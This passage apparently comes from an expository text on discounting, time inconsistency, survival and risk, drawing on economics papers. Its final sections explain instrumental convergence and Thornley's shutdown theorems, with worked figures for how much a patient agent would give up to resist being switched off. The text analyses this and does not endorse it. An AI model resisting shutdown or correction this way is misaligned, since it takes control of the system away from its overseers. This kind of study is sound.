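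The weight on the distant value can differ between streams. Drugeon and Ha-Huy measure one weight, $\chi_g$, by a permanent gain that begins very late, and another, $\chi_\ell$, by a permanent loss that begins very late. The agent uses $\chi_g$ when the distant value is higher than the close value, and $\chi_\ell$ when it is lower. For example, let $\chi_g = 0.2$ and $\chi_\ell = 0.6$, and let the agent start with 5 in every period. It would give up at most 0.25 of its close value to bring about a remote permanent gain of 1, but up to 0.75 to prevent a remote permanent loss of 1. Such an agent may look short-sighted when offered a distant improvement and far-sighted when threatened with a distant loss. A further axiom about mixing streams makes the two weights equal.

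### Why there may be no best plan

The two parts of such a formula can conflict, as they do in the fishery from the previous section. Suppose the owner's utility equals her catch, her discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9, and she puts half her weight on the discounted part, multiplied by $1-\delta$, and half on the limit. If she only discounted, she would leave 38.9 in the water, as before, but the limit is highest if she eventually leaves 50.

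If she moves from 38.9 to 50, she gives up 11.1 units of catch once and gains 0.62 in every later period. Moving now produces a net loss of 0.278 on the discounted part, after weighting. If she waits until period $N$, that loss is only $0.278 \times 0.9^N$. The gain on the limit is 0.309 no matter when she moves.

| Period in which she rebuilds the stock | Net gain over never rebuilding |
|---|---|
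| 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.212 |
| 50 | 0.307 |
| never | 0 |

Each delay improves the plan, but if she delays forever, she loses the whole gain. *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model* (Asheim and Ekeland, 2015) proves by the same argument that Chichilnisky's criterion with a constant discount rate has no best plan in Ramsey's growth model. The agent can improve any plan by following the discounter's best path for longer before turning to its long-run goal.

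An agent can't put off conservation when the damage is permanent. Suppose an owner has a stock of 100 ancient trees that never grow back. Felling a tree adds 1 to utility once, and a standing stock of $s$ trees adds $\ln s$ in every period. With $\delta = 0.9$ and no weight on the limit, she fells 90 at once and keeps 10. With half her weight on the limit she keeps 20, and with nine tenths on it she keeps all 100. A best plan exists in each case, because she can't fell the trees now and conserve them later. Chichilnisky also finds that her criterion differs most strikingly from discounting when decisions are irreversible. If people value a finite resource only for consuming it, her criterion gives the same path as discounting, because the highest consumption that such a resource can support forever is zero.

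A best plan can also exist for a renewable resource if the discount rate falls for more distant dates. In the problem Chichilnisky analyses, one exists if and only if the rate falls to zero. The discounted part alone then leads the owner to raise the stock gradually to the level that is best in the long run, so she has no separate sacrifice to put off. But because this path also reaches the highest limit, the weight on the limit no longer affects her plan.

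Asheim and Ekeland keep the constant discount rate but give up looking for a best plan. They treat the decision makers at successive moments as players in a game, each of whom takes her successors' rule as given. If the stock starts below the level at which a discounter would eventually hold it steady, the players do exactly what a discounter would do, despite the weight they put on the distant future. If it starts above that level, they may preserve more than a discounter would.

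They can do so because their successors' rule has a threshold. In the illustrative fishery, suppose that later owners will hold the stock at 50 as long as nobody has let it fall lower, and will otherwise run it down to 38.9. An owner who considers overfishing today can no longer count on someone to rebuild the stock later. She would gain 0.278 on the discounted part but lose 0.309 on the limit, so she does not overfish. In Asheim and Ekeland's model, players have no such incentive to rebuild a low stock to the threshold, because each controls the catch for only an instant and cannot raise the stock past the threshold alone.

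### Reversals, foresight and commitment

An owner who always plans to rebuild the stock later is time inconsistent, because when the chosen date arrives, she no longer wants to follow her plan. In period 0, she gives very little weight to the sacrifice of rebuilding in period 50. By period 50 she gives it full weight, while the weight on the limit has stayed the same. According to *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism* (Millner, 2016), Robert Strotz derived ordinary discounting in 1955 by requiring time consistency of an agent that adds up weighted utilities and applies the same weights afresh at each date. Any such agent whose discount factor varies with distance in time will sometimes reverse its choices.

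The most widely used example is the formula

$$u_0 + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots)$$

with a present-bias factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything except the current period. As Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, recount, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 for generations that care more about themselves than about any later generation, and David Laibson applied it to individual people in 1997.

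Suppose a farmer has $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.99$ per year, and must choose between a feast worth 10 and one worth 15 a year later. If the earlier feast is today, she compares 10 with $0.6 \times 0.99 \times 15 = 8.9$ and chooses the earlier feast. If the earlier feast is a year away, she compares 5.9 with 8.8 and plans to wait for the later one. When that year has passed, she faces the first choice and takes the earlier feast instead.

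What she does next depends on whether she foresees this. Suppose a farmer with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.99$ can repair her barn roof in any year, at a cost of 10, and the repair saves her 1 in every year after that. The savings are worth about 79 to her, so she wants the roof repaired. But waiting a year lowers the cost, as she sees it now, from 10 to 7.9, and she gives up savings worth only 0.8. A naive farmer believes she will repair the roof next year, but she reasons the same way every year and never does.

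A sophisticated farmer, who foresees her own later choices, would put off repairing the roof for one or two years but not for three, because three years of lost savings outweigh the benefit of delay. If she expects that she would otherwise wait three years, she repairs it now. She therefore repairs the roof within two years.

The sophisticated farmer may also want to commit herself, that is, to remove or penalise an option that she expects to misuse. A year before the feast, she could lend the grain to a neighbour who will return it only after the earlier date has passed. At that point, she values this arrangement at up to 2.9, the difference between 8.8 and 5.9. It is worth nothing to the naive farmer, because she expects to wait anyway. The arrangement is useless if the neighbour gives the grain back whenever the farmer asks.

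Time inconsistency does not have to come from undervaluing the future. Galperti and Strulovici describe an agent whose well-being depends on its current consumption and on its well-being at *all* later dates. Take three periods. In period 1, consumption in period 3 counts directly, through well-being in period 3, and again through well-being in period 2, when the agent will be looking forward to it. By period 2, its effect on well-being in period 2 is all that the agent considers. For example, let the agent give its own well-being one period ahead a weight of 0.45, two periods ahead $0.45^2$, and so on. The resulting weights on the utility of consumption are

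$$1,\quad 0.45,\quad 0.405,\quad 0.3645,\ \dots$$

which is the present-bias formula with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$. From period 1, a unit in period 3 is worth 0.9 of a unit in period 2, but when period 2 comes it is worth only 0.45. An agent that cares directly about its well-being in the next period alone, and about later periods only through that, is time consistent.

Evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. Chichilnisky cites studies in which people's implied discount rates fell from at least 15% a year for delays of up to about five years to 10% for about ten years, 5% for thirty to fifty years and around 2% for a hundred years. She calls this evidence tentative but reads it as support for preferences like those in her axioms. However, Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, point to simple laboratory choices in which many people appear time consistent.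 They also show that averaging over people with different constant discount rates produces a falling rate.

### When the members of a group discount differently

Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with a household of two people who get the same utility from everything they consume together. One has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other of 0.8, and they choose whatever gives the larger sum of their two values. Offered 10 units of utility now or 15 in the next period, they compare

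$$10+10 = 20 \qquad\text{with}\qquad 15\,(0.5+0.8) = 19.5$$

and take the 10. If both options move one period into the future, they compare 13 with 13.35 and prefer to wait. Each person alone is perfectly consistent, since the impatient one would always take the 10 and the patient one would always wait. Together they behave as if their discount factor were 0.65 for the first step, 0.77 between periods 5 and 6, and nearly 0.80 between periods 10 and 11, because the impatient member's stake in later periods shrinks faster.

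Such differences are common even in close families. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a man of 65 can expect to live about 50% longer than he will. They also suggest that one person with several motives may behave like a group. An agent that adds a short-sighted motive to a far-sighted one would then show the same reversals as the household.

Methods other than adding up values can also produce time inconsistency. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group have different discount factors, any method of combining their preferences is time inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one member. Majority voting can instead produce cycles, in which majorities prefer one stream to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, subjects chose payment streams for groups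 whose members discounted differently. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the proof assumes more than time consistency. They distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency means that the agent will still prefer tomorrow what it plans today.
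- Time invariance means that it ranks the streams ahead of it in the same way at every date.
- Stationarity means that, on a given date, its ranking of two streams stays the same if both start one period later.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. A group whose members discount differently cannot be stationary unless one member dictates its choices, so it must give up consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv build invariance into their definition, so under it such a group must be inconsistent.

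The group can be consistent if its members' voting weights change over time. Millner and Heal show that each member's weight must be multiplied every period by that member's discount factor. If the household starts with equal weights, the impatient member has 38% of the total weight after one period. With these new weights, the two choose in period 1 to wait for 15 rather than take 10, as they had planned. The drawback is that the impatient member's share falls to 0.9% after ten periods, which leaves the patient member deciding almost everything.

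Whether the impatient member should accept this depends on how one measures her welfare. If her welfare is the total over her whole life, counted from the start, the shrinking weights follow from treating both lives equally. If it is only what she still has ahead of her, she has reason to ask for an equal say in every period. Millner and Heal point out that her choices cannot show which measure is right, because both rank her future options in the same way. They find fixed weights hard to defend within a continuing group but more plausible when each period has a new generation.

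Generations can also avoid the inconsistency if people respect each other's disagreements about the future. In the basic version of Millner's model, each person cares about her own generation's consumption and about the next generation's well-being, as its members judge it by their own differing values. Suppose half of every generation gives the next one a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 0.8. Society as a whole then discounts at a constant factor of 0.65 and is time consistent. Each person applies her own weight to the first step and 0.65 to every later step.

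The patient half therefore gives utility ten generations away a weight of 0.017, and the impatient half gives it a weight of 0.001. If each half expected its descendants to share its values, these weights would be 0.107 and 0.010.

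## Does a longer horizon make an agent pay more for survival and avoid risk?

The savers and owners described so far could count on surviving for as long as their plans required. Few agents can, but many can use resources to improve their chances of survival. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways to guard against a loss. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a lightning rod does for a barn. Self-insurance makes it smaller if it happens, as owning a second barn does. An agent can do little to reduce the loss of its own existence unless somebody else will carry on its work, so it must rely mainly on self-protection.

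### What a lower hazard is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of utility per period and faces a constant hazard rate $h$. As before, its discount factor and its chance of lasting another period multiply, so its expected discounted total is

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t(1-h)^t=\frac{1}{1-\delta(1-h)}$$

The table shows what the agent gains if the hazard falls permanently from 2% to 1%. The last column gives the largest share of its income it would pay each period to keep the hazard at 1%.

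| Discount factor | Value at 2% | Value at 1% | Gain | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 47.7 | 91.0 | 43.3 | 48% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would pay almost 17 periods' income for the lower hazard, which is about 24 times as much as an agent with a factor of 0.90 would pay. If $V$ is the value at the old hazard $h$ and $V'$ the value at the new hazard $h'$, the gain is exactly

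$$V'-V=\delta\,(h-h')\,V\,V'$$

Patience raises both $V$ and $V'$, so it raises their product even faster.

An agent's patience also affects whether further reductions in hazard are worth less to it than earlier ones. A second halving of the hazard, from 1% to 0.5%, is worth only 0.4 periods' income at a discount factor of 0.90, less than the first halving. At 0.99 it is worth 16.6, about the same as the first. At 1, where the agent does not discount the future, it is worth 100, twice as much as the first, and each further halving is worth more than the one before.

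The same reasoning applies to dangerous bets. If the ordinary hazard is 1% and a bet carries an extra 5% chance of ending the agent, then to accept the bet the agent needs an immediate gain of about 0.4 at a discount factor of 0.90, 2.5 at 0.99, and 5 at 1.

A hazard that the agent cannot remove limits all these amounts, because $V$ can never exceed $1/h$. Suppose the agent faces a total hazard of 11% and can remove only one percentage point of it. Removing that point is worth 0.24 periods' income at a discount factor of 0.90, 0.76 at 0.99, and 0.91 at 1. However patient the agent is, it won't give up one period's income for the improvement, because the remaining hazard will probably end it soon anyway. If the agent could remove the other dangers too, the same percentage point would be worth far more.

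This does not make the patient agent averse to risk in general. It maximises an expected total, so it would swap a sure income of 1 per period for a coin toss each period that yields either 0 or 2.1, as long as a bad toss did not threaten its survival. The formula also assumes that each further period is worth having. If each period brought a loss, a patient agent would have more reason to stop existing than an impatient one.

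### Survival as a means

The formula treats everything after the agent's end as worthless to it. This fits an agent that cares only about its own experiences, but a long-run agent still cares how distant outcomes turn out when it is gone. Let $V$ be the value of the future if the agent survives into the next period, and $S$ the value, by its own standards, if it doesn't. An extra probability $p$ of surviving until then is worth

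$$p\,\delta\,(V-S)$$

If nobody else will continue the agent's work, $S$ is zero and survival is worth as much as before. If a successor shares its aims and is equally capable, $S$ equals $V$, and the agent has no reason to give up anything to survive. If the successor would do better, $S$ is greater than $V$, and the agent prefers to be replaced.

Suppose a project earns 1 per period for as long as somebody runs it. The present agent has a 2% chance of ceasing to exist each period. It can hand everything to a successor whose chance is 1%, but the handover ends the agent itself. At a discount factor of 0.99, the project is worth 33.6 to the agent if it keeps running it and 50.3 if a faithful successor takes over. If an unfaithful successor would be worth nothing to the agent, it will hand over when the successor has more than a 67% chance of being faithful. This threshold rises to 92% at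 a discount factor of 0.90 and falls to 50% at a discount factor of 1.

In this example the more patient agent is more willing to sacrifice itself, but if it had no successor, the same patience would make it give up more to survive. A mixed agent may also enjoy being alive. If that adds 0.1 per period, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the agent requires a probability of 73% instead of 67% to sacrifice itself. Whether an artificial agent would give something up to avoid being switched off depends partly on the same comparison between $V$ and $S$.

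### When an agent can run out of resources

So far the agent's hazard did not depend on how well it was doing. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that stop when they run out of resources. An agent has a budget $b$ and chooses an action in each of $T$ rounds. The action leads to a random reward $R$, which may be negative and which changes the budget:

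$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\max(-b_{t-1},\,R_t)$$

The budget can't fall below zero, and once it reaches zero the agent stops for good. The agent wants the largest expected sum of rewards over the $T$ rounds and does not discount. The value of having a budget $b$ at the start of round $t$ is then

$$v_t(b)=\underbrace{E\big[\max(-b,R)\big]}_{\text{limited liability}}+\underbrace{\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b')}_{\text{survival}}$$

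The first term is the expected reward in the current round, with losses cut off at the budget. An agent with a budget of 10 can lose only 10, so a possible loss of 100 is no worse for it than a possible loss of 10. This limited liability makes risky actions more attractive. The second term is the expected value of the later rounds, counting only cases in which the agent still has some budget left, so it favors safe actions.

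Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a user. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a very detailed one.

| Action | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
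| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the best average effect. But with one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because it doesn't bear most of the loss of 100. This remains its best choice in that round for any budget up to 50.

The assistant has more to lose from ending the conversation when many rounds remain. Ten requests for detail raise its budget from 10 to 20 without any risk. A single very detailed answer does the same in one round, but has a 5% chance of ending the conversation. The slow route takes nine extra rounds, which would otherwise earn about 7 each, or 63 in total. The quick route loses 5% of all later rewards on average, or about 0.35 for each remaining round. The slow route therefore becomes better once roughly 180 rounds remain.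 Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the optimal policies and found that the assistant stops choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

In their general results, an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the best average reward. In the example, a budget of 100 per remaining round is enough, because no run of bad luck could exhaust it. The required budget falls as fewer rounds remain.

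For poor agents with a long horizon, they give a condition under which the agent picks whatever is most likely to keep it going for one more round. Let $\beta$ be the smallest amount by which the safest action beats the others in its chance of surviving the round, and $\varepsilon$ the most immediate reward that the agent gives up by choosing it. Let $\bar v$ and $\underline{v}$ be the highest and lowest values that the later rounds can have for an agent that is still running. The agent plays safe if

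$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon+\bar v-\underline{v}}{\bar v}$$

$\bar v$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The difference $\bar v-\underline{v}$ need not grow as fast if a poor agent can build up its budget within a few rounds and then play normally. The right-hand side then shrinks towards zero, and even a tiny survival advantage decides the choice. This last step is informal and doesn't work if poor agents cannot recover. Another theorem gives a similar condition for choosing the action with the best chance of lasting until the final round.

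The theorem gives the opposite result for poor agents near the end. They choose the action with the highest expected gain counting only its good outcomes, however bad the others are. The theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the last round of the assistant example, it covers only budgets up to 0.5, but the agent gambles at budgets up to 50.

The simulations compare the agent's expected total reward with what it would get if it could never run out of budget and always took the action with the highest average reward. In the assistant example, an agent with a low budget and few rounds gets more than this benchmark because it doesn't bear the full amount of its worst losses. With more rounds it gets less than the benchmark because it spends many of them on safe, low-reward actions, and the shortfall is largest for the smallest budgets. As the budget increases, the difference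 disappears. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with ten randomly generated actions.

The third simulation is a gamble in which a silver coin always pays 1 and a golden coin either pays 10 or loses 10, with equal chances. Silver is safer and pays more on average. Yet an agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play should start with gold, because its expected final budget is then 6.875, compared with 6.5 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds, it should start with silver, which gives it an expected final budget of at least 11, compared with 10 if it starts with gold.

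They also tested five language models on this gamble. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose the golden coin when they could reason without a time limit and the silver coin when the prompt told them to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for these trials. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's calculation ignored limited liability and would have favoured the silver coin for any number of rounds, so its correct choice does not show that it took the horizon into account.

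An agent often acts for somebody else, called the principal, whose horizon may be longer than its own. Planning over more rounds takes more computation, so a designer may shorten the agent's horizon. In the assistant example, an agent that plans 50 rounds ahead would give the very detailed answer at a budget of 10, while a principal who looks 200 rounds ahead would want it to ask for more detail. The two can disagree about what to do even when they agree on how good each outcome is. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the number of extra rounds the agent must consider before it switches to the safer action is roughly proportional to the value of its current plan divided by the safer action's survival advantage. If that advantage is small, the agent may need a much longer horizon to choose the safer action.

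Heavier penalties for bad outcomes don't help when the principal has to bear the losses that exceed the agent's budget. An agent with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the loss from a very detailed answer is 100 or 1,000. The principal can instead raise the reward for the outcome of asking for detail. This works because a very detailed answer never leads to that outcome. If every available action can lead to the bad outcome, no change to the rewards can rule it out.

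### Why a profit-maximising firm eventually fails

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose capital rises or falls with random earnings and shrinks when it pays money out to its owners. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Its manager maximises the expected sum of all payouts, discounted at an interest rate $r$. Money that has been paid out is safe from the firm's later losses, so in this model it is profitable to let the firm run a risk that eventually destroys it.

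A unit of capital paid out is worth exactly 1 to the owners, while a unit kept in a firm with little capital is worth more than 1 because it also makes failure less likely. Each further unit kept adds less protection, until at some threshold $b^*$ keeping a unit is worth no more than paying it out. The best policy is therefore to pay out nothing while capital is below the threshold and to pay out any excess above it at once.

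Under this policy the stock never rises above $b^*$, so a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. Each time the stock is at the threshold, it has some probability $q$ of hitting zero before it returns to the threshold. The firm survives $n$ such rounds with probability $(1-q)^n$, which falls to zero as $n$ grows. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm fails with probability 1 and that its expected lifetime is finite.

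To see how patience affects this, take the simplest version of the model, in which earnings have a fixed mean $m$ and variance $s$ per year. Below the threshold, the value $V$ of a firm with capital $y$ satisfies

$$rV(y)=m\,V'(y)+\tfrac{s}{2}\,V''(y)$$

with $V(0)=0$. At the best threshold, $V'(b^*)=1$ and $V''(b^*)=0$. The solution is

$$b^*=\frac{2}{\theta_1+\theta_2}\,\ln\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}$$

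where $\theta_1$ and $-\theta_2$ are the positive and negative roots of $\tfrac{s}{2}\theta^2+m\theta-r=0$. As an illustration, suppose the firm earns 1 a year on average, with a variance of 4, and starts with its stock at the threshold.

| Interest rate | Yearly discount factor | Threshold | Expected years until failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.905 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 15.2 | 4,000 |
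| 0.1% | 0.999 | 24.8 | 480,000 |

Each time the interest rate falls by a factor of ten, the firm keeps another nine or ten years' average earnings in reserve, and its expected lifetime increases more than a hundredfold. But the threshold stays finite at any positive interest rate, so the firm still fails eventually. Its expected lifetime grows roughly with the square of its mean horizon, so a very patient firm usually fails only at a date to which it gives almost no weight. At an interest rate of zero, there is no best threshold, because raising it always increases the expected total payout, just as the feast is always worth postponing.

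Other policies allow the firm to survive forever. Dutta and Radner's simplest example is a firm that pays out a constant amount $w$ per year, less than its mean earnings. If it starts with capital $y$, it never fails with probability

$$1-e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

Its stock tends to grow over time, so later runs of bad luck are less and less likely to exhaust it. If the illustrative firm starts with 15.2 and pays out 0.9 a year, it has a 53% chance of lasting forever. At an interest rate of 1%, however, its expected payouts are worth only about 70 to its owners, compared with 100 under the threshold policy, because much of the capital that protects the firm never reaches them.

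When the manager can also choose how risky the firm's business is, the best policy is to be cautious near failure and take more risk as capital increases. With almost no capital left, the manager picks the business with the highest ratio of mean earnings to variance, which is exactly what someone who cared only about the firm's survival would pick. At the threshold, the manager picks the business with the highest mean earnings, whatever its variance.

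This seems to contradict Jarne Ornia and colleagues, whose poor agents gamble when the final date is near, but the models differ in two relevant ways. Dutta and Radner's firm has no final date, so it always has a future to protect. Its capital also changes continuously and never jumps below zero, so it cannot make a bet that would lose more than it owns. The firm therefore gains nothing from limited liability when it is near failure.

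Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, extends the result to firms whose earnings and risks grow with their assets, provided that returns to scale are limited. These firms also fail with certainty if they can pay out any excess immediately. If payouts are capped, a firm that can always pay out faster than it earns still fails eventually, but one whose mean earnings exceed the cap may grow large enough to avoid failure, because its manager cannot pay out as much as would be profitable.

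Dutta and Radner responded to the economist Milton Friedman's argument that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profits. In their model, a firm that sacrifices some profit for survival can still attract investors if it is productive enough to offer them the market rate of return. If enough of these firms start up, then after a long time most surviving firms are not profit maximisers, even if new firms keep entering the market.

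### Do people pay too much for survival?

*Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) turns Dutta and Radner's model into a laboratory game. Each subject has an account whose balance moves up or down by a fixed step five times a second, slightly more often up than down. Before each period, the subject sets a threshold, and the computer pays out anything above it. If the account runs out, it is bankrupt for the rest of the period. The period has the same small probability of ending at every step, and when it ends, the subject loses any money still in the account. This risk takes the place of discounting.

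In the main experiment, a threshold of 7 maximises expected earnings under two sets of parameters. Under one set, most accounts with this threshold survive until the period ends, and subjects moved decisively towards the best threshold as they gained experience. Under the other, only 15% survive, and subjects kept their thresholds too high throughout. They gave up expected earnings to keep their accounts alive, even though they were paid only for withdrawals.

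In one variation reported in Oprea's *Supplement* (2014) to the article, 23 subjects each had four independent accounts, with the same threshold applied to all four. The best threshold was 10.84, almost exactly what the formula above gives for these parameters. At this threshold, a single account had a 33% chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one of the four survived was about 80%. If subjects had disliked only the experience of losing everything, or had needed more feedback, they should have come closer to the best threshold. But towards the end of 50 periods, their median threshold was 23, compared with 24.5 for 11 subjects who had one account each. The control group was so small that the test could have missed a moderate improvement, but both groups kept more than twice the best amount.

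Another 159 subjects could change their threshold at any time during a period. When survival was likely under the best policy, median thresholds settled near the best values, which were about 10 in one version and 22 in another. When survival was unlikely, subjects chose similar thresholds in both versions, well above the best value in each.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this behaviour. A high threshold makes the account safer but makes the subject's earnings riskier, because money in the account is exposed to bad luck and to the random end of the period, while withdrawn money is safe. In Oprea's calculations, a moderately risk-averse subject in the low-survival game should lower the threshold from 7 to between 2 and 6, and an extremely risk-averse subject should withdraw everything at once and accept certain bankruptcy. Boredom may have contributed when subjects could change their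 thresholds during a period, since bankrupt subjects had nothing left to do. But subjects also kept too much in the main experiment, where they made no further choices after the start of a period.

Oprea concludes that people have a bias towards survival, which leads them to treat survival as a sign of success even when pursuing it reduces their earnings. The game's rules fixed the horizon over which a subject could earn money, so the large reserves were not evidence of unusual patience. Outside the laboratory, an agent that devotes a lot of resources to its own survival may have a long horizon, or it may value survival more than its other aims can justify.

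### When extinction is avoidable

Dutta and Radner's firm accepts eventual failure at every discount factor below 1, but an agent whose patience has no such limit behaves differently. In their 2014 draft, Khan and Stinchcombe add three kinds of chance to the fishery. The owner measures the stock with some error, the stock's growth varies randomly, and the actual catch can differ from the planned one. If she overestimates the stock and catches more than she intended, she may wipe it out.

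Khan and Stinchcombe consider an owner whose planning horizon grows without limit. Suppose that, as it grows, she can choose policies under which the probability of extinction before any fixed date falls to zero, while average utility over her horizon stays above zero. They prove that a policy that leads to extinction in finite time then cannot be optimal, because the time before extinction becomes a vanishing share of the horizon and the policy's average utility falls to zero.

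The safer policy does not need to be nearly as productive. Suppose an owner can catch 12.5 per period with a 1% risk of extinction each period, or 11 with no risk, and that her utility equals her catch. She chooses the safe policy if

$$\frac{11}{1-\delta}>\frac{12.5}{1-0.99\,\delta}$$

which is true for discount factors above about 0.932. If the safe catch were only 1 instead of 11, she would still choose it at any discount factor above about 0.9991. A sufficiently patient owner would thus give up more than nine tenths of her catch to avoid extinction. At a factor of 0.999 she would still prefer the risky policy, which is worth 1,137 to her, compared with 1,000 for the safe one.

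The profit-maximising firm is consistent with this result. At each discount factor below 1, its policy eventually destroys it. But as the firm becomes more patient, it raises its threshold, and if it starts with its capital at that threshold, the probability that it fails before any fixed date falls towards zero.

Khan and Stinchcombe see their results as support for forms of the precautionary principle, the idea that serious or irreversible dangers justify caution even before their size is known. Patient agents also put a high value on research into possible harms and on keeping decisions reversible. But the argument for giving up almost anything to avoid extinction applies only where extinction is avoidable. If the owner faces a 1% hazard each period however little she catches, for example from a disease she can't prevent, the fishery lasts 100 periods on average and she has no reason to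 accept a catch of 1 instead of 12.5. Similarly, a civilisation that weighs safety against faster growth needs to know how much of its risk it can remove.

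## Does patience make an artificial agent resist being switched off?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable artificial agent reasons to stay in existence, keep its goal and gain resources. A chess machine wins fewer games if somebody switches it off, reprograms it to lose, or takes away most of its computing power. Nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because survival is a means to winning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

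This argument shows that the agent has a reason to stay on, but not how much it would give up to do so. As with the agents in the previous section, that amount depends on its patience and on whether a successor would continue its work.

Most agents also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. An agent that wants to discover facts and to respect its users' wishes serves only the first goal if it stays on against their will. Its choice then depends on how it weighs the two goals. Thorstad adds that if an agent's continued operation would lead to a catastrophe, the catastrophe would also set back many of the goals the agent might have.

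### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems about when these demands conflict. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and a probability distribution over trajectories a lottery.

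One theorem links preferences to actions. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely, and that its choice affects nothing else. If it prefers the future it expects without a press, it makes the press less likely. If it prefers the future with a press, it makes the press more likely. Thornley's proof needs six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
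- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It predicts what it will do or get in the next period and judges its present actions accordingly.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It does not mind if probability moves between lotteries to which it is indifferent.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

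Another theorem concerns how often an agent has a preference about whether the button is pressed. Besides the first two conditions, it requires completeness, which means that between any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and if it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer that one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, with 0 to 5 discoveries, and between lives of the same length it prefers the one with more discoveries. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because if it were indifferent between one short life and two different long lives, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long lives, but it prefers the one with more discoveries. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs.

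The theorem about patience concerns what the agent will pay. It needs the same conditions as the theorem about the 36 pairs. It also assumes that the agent judges a trajectory only by its utility in each period and by the time of shutdown. Let $i$ be the agent's utility in an early period and $j$ its utility in a later one. The agent is patient in this situation if it would give up $e$ early to gain $ke$ later, and would refuse an extra $e$ early if it cost $le$ later. With $\succ$ for "is preferred to",

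$$(i-e,\;j+ke)\;\succ\;(i,\;j)\;\succ\;(i+e,\;j-le)$$

Now compare $(i, j)$ with $(i, \text{shutdown})$, in which the agent's life ends before the later period. If the agent likes $(i,j)$ at least as much, then

$$(i-e,\;j+ke)\;\succ\;(i,\;\text{shutdown})$$

and it will sacrifice $e$ to keep running. If it likes $(i, \text{shutdown})$ at least as much, then

$$(i,\;\text{shutdown})\;\succ\;(i+e,\;j-le)$$

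and it will sacrifice $e$ to make sure that it shuts down. By completeness, at least one of these must hold. A more patient agent needs less compensation per unit of sacrifice, so $k$ and $l$ can be smaller. For the same later amounts $ke$ and $le$, the sacrifice $e$ can then be larger.

Thornley applies this to the fact-discovering agent. To be of much use, the agent should prefer 101 discoveries in the second period to 50 in the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after an empty period, it will give up 50 discoveries to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from making the 101. An agent that discounts at $\delta = 0.5$ would barely make this trade, while one with $\delta = 0.99$ would give up almost 100 discoveries for the same 101.

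The price can rise much faster than this when the agent has a long future to lose. Suppose that it earns 1 per period and faces a 50% chance of shutdown at the start of period 10, with no other danger. Preventing the shutdown is worth

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\delta^{10}+\delta^{11}+\dots\right)=\frac{\delta^{10}}{2(1-\delta)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would give up at most 1.7 to resist being switched off, which is about a quarter of the value of its first ten periods. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit rises to 45. The first ten periods are worth only 9.6 in total, so the agent would give up everything it could earn before the switch-off date if necessary.

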